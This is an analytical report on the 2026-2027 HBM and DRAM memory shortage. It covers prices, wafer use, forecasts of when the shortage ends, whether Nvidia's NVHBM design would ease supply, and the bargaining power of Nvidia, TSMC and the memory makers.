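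HBM prices lagged because the makers set them once a year, while most DRAM prices change every quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, a wafer of DDR5 server memory began to bring in more revenue than a wafer of HBM, according to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026). The makers therefore had a good argument for higher HBM prices in 2027. Analysts cited in TrendForce's August report expected an increase of more than 50%, and UBS expected about 79%.

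TrendForce has since given a price range of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4 in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). A 36 GB stack holds 288 gigabits, so it would cost between $864 and $1,584. Eight stacks would add between about $6,900 and $12,700 to an accelerator's cost.

Paying more won't get buyers much more HBM for 2027. Samsung has already sold that year's supply at its target prices and still gets requests for more, according to 권's report on the company's October earnings call. SK hynix said on its own call that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029 and that customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*).

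박 (2026) reports in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"* that signed long-term contracts cover just over half of SK hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. Customers have concrete plans to buy the rest, but those plans are still under discussion and could change, so "sold out" slightly overstates how much of the later years' capacity is committed.

Buyers without such contracts may be much worse off. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that industry sources expected DRAM supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. That estimate more likely describes the supply left for buyers outside the big contracts than total production, which TrendForce expects to grow in 2027.

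### How much wafer area does HBM need?

HBM worsens the shortage of ordinary DRAM because it needs more silicon for the same number of bits. TrendForce estimated HBM's share of both wafers and bits, which is enough to work out the difference. For the end of 2026:

(0.22 ÷ 0.09) ÷ (0.78 ÷ 0.91) ≈ 2.9

| End of year | HBM's share of DRAM wafers | HBM's share of DRAM bits | Wafers per bit, compared with other DRAM |
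|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 times |
| 2026 | 22% | 9% | 2.9 times |
| 2027 | 30% | 13% | 2.9 times |

A maker that moves a wafer from DDR5 to HBM gets only about a third as many bits from it. This threefold difference accounts for dies that fail their tests, because TrendForce counts all the wafers that enter the factory. It may be slightly overstated, since HBM production is growing and the wafers counted now will not yield finished chips for months.

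Newer generations of HBM may not improve the ratio. Samsung expects HBM4E and HBM5 to limit supply further because their dies are larger and need more layers of metal wiring. NVHBM doesn't affect this because it doesn't change the DRAM dies.

### New factories and the end of the shortage

SK hynix plans to bring its M15X factory in Cheongju, South Korea, to full capacity by the end of 2026 and use it for HBM4, according to 杨's *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元* (2026). The first factory at its new site in Yongin should increase production in 2027. The company also plans to double its memory capacity within five years, according to 권's *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* (2026).

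SK hynix is also protecting itself against a glut. It will construct the buildings at Yongin and another Cheongju site, M17, earlier than planned, but open the cleanrooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*). The new factories could therefore produce less than their size suggests if the company sees prices weakening.

Forecasts for the end of the shortage differ by about two years:

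| Forecaster | Expectation |
|---|---|
| TrendForce, main scenario | ordinary DRAM prices level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from the first quarter of 2028 |
| TrendForce, weaker scenario | prices fall from the fourth quarter of 2027 |
| Samsung | supply remains tight in 2028 |
| SK hynix | demand exceeds supply until 2030 |

TrendForce's two scenarios come from its 27 November outlook, which GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) summarised. Server makers and cloud companies had become more cautious about 2027 and 2028, partly because US policy might slow data centre construction. They also thought Nvidia might change how it finances neoclouds, the smaller companies that rent out AI chips (第一财经, *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温*, 2026).

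The market has absorbed the first cuts easily. When some Chinese cloud companies reduced their server DRAM orders, North American companies took most of the freed supply, according to GeekRadar. TrendForce lowered its 2027 DRAM revenue forecast to $1.153 trillion, which would still be 69% higher than in 2026 (IT之家, *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平*, 2026).

The forecasts conflict less than they seem to. TrendForce's forecast covers ordinary DRAM prices, and HBM could stay scarce after those prices start to fall. Prices can also fall from a very high level while supply is still fairly tight. But SK hynix and Samsung benefit from predicting a long shortage, since customers who believe them will sign long contracts. TrendForce doesn't sell memory, so its forecast deserves somewhat more weight.

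### Would NVHBM save any DRAM?

An accelerator designer could use NVHBM to reach a given bandwidth with fewer stacks. Suppose that a standard HBM4E stack delivers 3.3 TB/s, that NVHBM adds the full 30%, and that each DRAM die holds 32 gigabits:

| Memory on one accelerator | DRAM dies | Capacity | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 standard stacks, 12 layers | 96 | 384 GB | 26.4 TB/s |
| 7 NVHBM stacks, 12 layers | 84 | 336 GB | 30.0 TB/s |
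| 8 NVHBM stacks, 12 layers | 96 | 384 GB | 34.3 TB/s |
| 8 standard stacks, 8 layers | 64 | 256 GB | 26.4 TB/s |
| 8 NVHBM stacks, 8 layers | 64 | 256 GB | 34.3 TB/s |

Seven NVHBM stacks have 14% more bandwidth than eight standard ones but 12.5% less capacity. A language model's weights take up the same space in both cases, so the space left for users' conversations shrinks by more than 12.5%. If the weights need 200 GB, that space drops from 184 GB to 136 GB, or by 26%.

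If each user needs 15.75 GB of KV cache, as in the earlier Llama example, the chip with eight standard stacks could serve 11 users at once, while the chip with seven NVHBM stacks could serve only 8. If reading memory is the only limit on speed, each user would get text 30% faster on the NVHBM chip (92 tokens per second instead of 71), but the chip's total output would be about 5% lower (737 tokens per second instead of 778). An operator that wants to serve as many people as possible would choose the chip with eight standard stacks.

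NVHBM still makes better use of the DRAM. In this example, the seven-stack chip generates about 8% more text per gigabyte of memory than the standard one, and a chip with eight NVHBM stacks generates 30% more. With the eight-stack chip, an operator with a fixed amount of work could buy 23% fewer accelerators (1 − 1 ÷ 1.3). But with demand at twice the supply, operators would probably buy just as many and serve more users.

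Even if every accelerator switched from eight HBM stacks to seven, the effect on the shortage would be modest. HBM will use about 30% of DRAM wafers at the end of 2027, so the switch would free 3.75% of all DRAM wafers. If those wafers were used for ordinary DRAM, they would supply just under 5% of the industry's total bits. SK hynix expects DRAM demand to grow by around 25% in 2027.

### Shorter stacks save more

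Chip companies can already stretch their HBM supply without NVHBM by using stacks with fewer layers. Nvidia reportedly asked Samsung and SK hynix for a larger share of 8-layer HBM4 for Vera Rubin (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*). In September, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported a similar change from 12 layers to 8 for Rubin Ultra.

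SK hynix said on its October call that customers want to build as many accelerators as they can from a limited memory supply, so they spread the same total capacity over more stacks. For example, 192 DRAM dies make 16 stacks of 12 layers, enough for two accelerators with eight stacks each, or 24 stacks of 8 layers, enough for three. The shorter stacks have equally wide interfaces, so each accelerator can keep its full bandwidth.

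Denser dies also reduce the capacity lost by using a shorter stack. Twelve 24-gigabit dies hold 36 GB, while eight 32-gigabit dies hold 32 GB, or 11% less.

Nvidia may be willing to give up more than that. According to 권, it tested samples of Rubin Ultra with 192 GB and 256 GB of memory, far below the 1 TB it had announced. But that comparison may exaggerate the cut. In June, TrendForce expected 384 GB per Rubin Ultra GPU, which suggests that some sources count the large package as two GPUs. Keeping the same number of stacks but reducing each from 12 layers to 8 would take the memory from 384 GB to 256 GB.

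Other companies are looking at similar savings. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said all of its customers were trying to optimise their memory configurations, and some cloud companies are considering lower-capacity HBM for their own chips (권, 2026, *HBM 공급난에 엔비디아·AMD 사양 조정…삼성·SK 몸값 더 오르나*). These buyers are giving up capacity to protect bandwidth and the number of chips they can build. They might like NVHBM for its bandwidth, but would probably combine it with shorter stacks before removing a whole stack.

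NVHBM could even make supply tighter if it needs unusually fast DRAM, because fewer dies pass testing at higher speeds. 董 mentions media reports that Nvidia quietly lowered its bandwidth target for HBM4 to ease supply pressure. If those reports are right, memory makers already struggle to produce enough fast stacks of the current generation.

### Larger processors and more base dies

The space that NVHBM frees on the processor could also increase demand for DRAM. If designers fill it with arithmetic circuits, the chip can serve more users, and each additional user needs memory for a KV cache. Designers could instead fit more memory stacks around the processor, as Marvell proposed, which would use more DRAM per chip.

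NVHBM could also create a shortage of base dies. If Nvidia has TSMC make them on its 3-nanometre process, as the Korean press reported, they will compete with processors for factory capacity. A base die is roughly 100 square millimetres, so the eight on one accelerator would need about as much silicon as a very large compute die.

A wafer has room for about 640 dies of that size. A million accelerators with eight stacks each would need at least 12,500 wafers for the base dies alone, and more once TSMC discards the defective ones. Switching from 12-layer stacks to 8-layer stacks would also require 50% more base dies for the same amount of DRAM.

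TSMC hasn't published how much 3-nanometre capacity it could spare for NVHBM base dies. Samsung is reportedly studying its own foundry as a backup, which suggests it considers a bottleneck possible. If NVHBM uses the same DRAM dies as standard HBM4E, a memory maker that runs out of Nvidia's base dies could put its DRAM on standard ones instead, but customers with processors designed for NVHBM couldn't use those stacks.

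### Will the shortage outlast NVHBM's development?

Any NVHBM made in 2027 would have to come from supply that memory makers have already largely promised to customers. Nvidia could convert part of its own order to NVHBM, but that would add no DRAM to the market.

If NVHBM follows HBM4's schedule, the first servers with it might be ready around the middle of 2028. In TrendForce's main scenario, ordinary DRAM prices would have been falling for several months by then. If SK hynix is right, the shortage would last about two more years, and NVHBM's better use of each gigabyte would be valuable. Nvidia presumably chose the design for its performance, since it couldn't have known years in advance how tight the market would be.

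### Who has more bargaining power?

Nvidia's interest in base dies was partly commercial from the beginning. In 2025, unnamed industry sources described its plan to design them as a way to control costs and weaken the negotiating position of SK hynix and TSMC, according to TrendForce. With one specification for all three makers, Nvidia could compare their prices directly and move orders between them. It would also take over design work that the makers had hoped to sell as part of their own custom HBM.

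The plan may not work against TSMC. If Nvidia requires every memory maker to use TSMC's process, as reported, TSMC becomes harder to replace.

The memory makers would also keep most of the work. Even at the high end of the 2025 estimates, TSMC's base dies made up only about 20% of the cost of producing SK hynix's HBM4. Most of the rest is DRAM and stacking, which Nvidia can't do. The makers' current results also count against Counterpoint Research's opinion that the base die decides who controls the platform. SK hynix made an operating profit of $62.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which was 80% of its revenue, according to *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026).

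When Nvidia opened talks in May 2025 about HBM3E for 2026, buyers had more bargaining power than suppliers, and early prices were well below those of 2025 (I-Connect007, *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*). Within a few months, the market began to shift in suppliers' favor. A common base die would have been very useful to Nvidia in May 2025, because Nvidia could have threatened to move its orders to another maker, but that threat carries little weight when the other two makers have nothing left to sell.

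Memory makers can also use their wafers for ordinary server memory such as DDR5. By August 2026, HBM's profit margin was an estimated 40 percentage points below DDR5's, according to TrendForce's summary of Korean reports. A maker that dislikes Nvidia's terms for NVHBM could earn more from DDR5, at least until HBM's higher prices for 2027 take effect.

HBM market shares have become more even. SK hynix was Nvidia's largest HBM supplier in 2025, but the research firm Bernstein estimated that Samsung overtook SK hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, as 권 and 박 reported. Samsung gave no percentage, but said its HBM share had reached its target of matching its share of the whole DRAM market. Micron had 22.4% of revenue from all DRAM, not just HBM, in the last quarter of 2025, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. Two leaders of similar size would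 give Nvidia more room to negotiate than one dominant supplier, but only when both have spare capacity.

SK hynix has signed long-term contracts with 14 customers, usually for five years, with deposits and an agreed price range. The deposits protect SK hynix if demand collapses, and the price range protects customers by limiting what it can charge in a shortage. TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) found that such agreements already restrict price rises for several US cloud companies. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* still forecasts that the three makers will earn about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028.

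These contracts could also weaken the effect of a common base die after the shortage. Samsung wants them to cover 60% to 70% of its capacity in 2030. Nvidia could then move only the orders it hasn't already committed to a particular maker.

Nvidia can pass much of the cost of memory on to its customers, so it doesn't urgently need lower prices. It reportedly plans to raise server prices by more than 15% in early 2027. Fubon Research estimated that Nvidia could keep a gross margin of 75% to 80% even if HBM4 cost nearly twice as much as HBM3E. Supply matters more to Nvidia, which may explain its $500 billion partnership with SK Group, SK hynix's parent. The two companies will develop several configurations of HBM4 and HBM4E together, according to 권. The partnership brings Nvidia closer to one supplier while it is promising customers a choice of several.

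NVHBM customers have the weakest position in a shortage. If Nvidia's own GPUs use the same stacks, Amazon and others will compete for supply with Nvidia, which designed the base die and buys far more memory than they do. Nvidia hasn't said whether it will reserve any supply for these customers, or who would get memory first if the makers can't fill every order.
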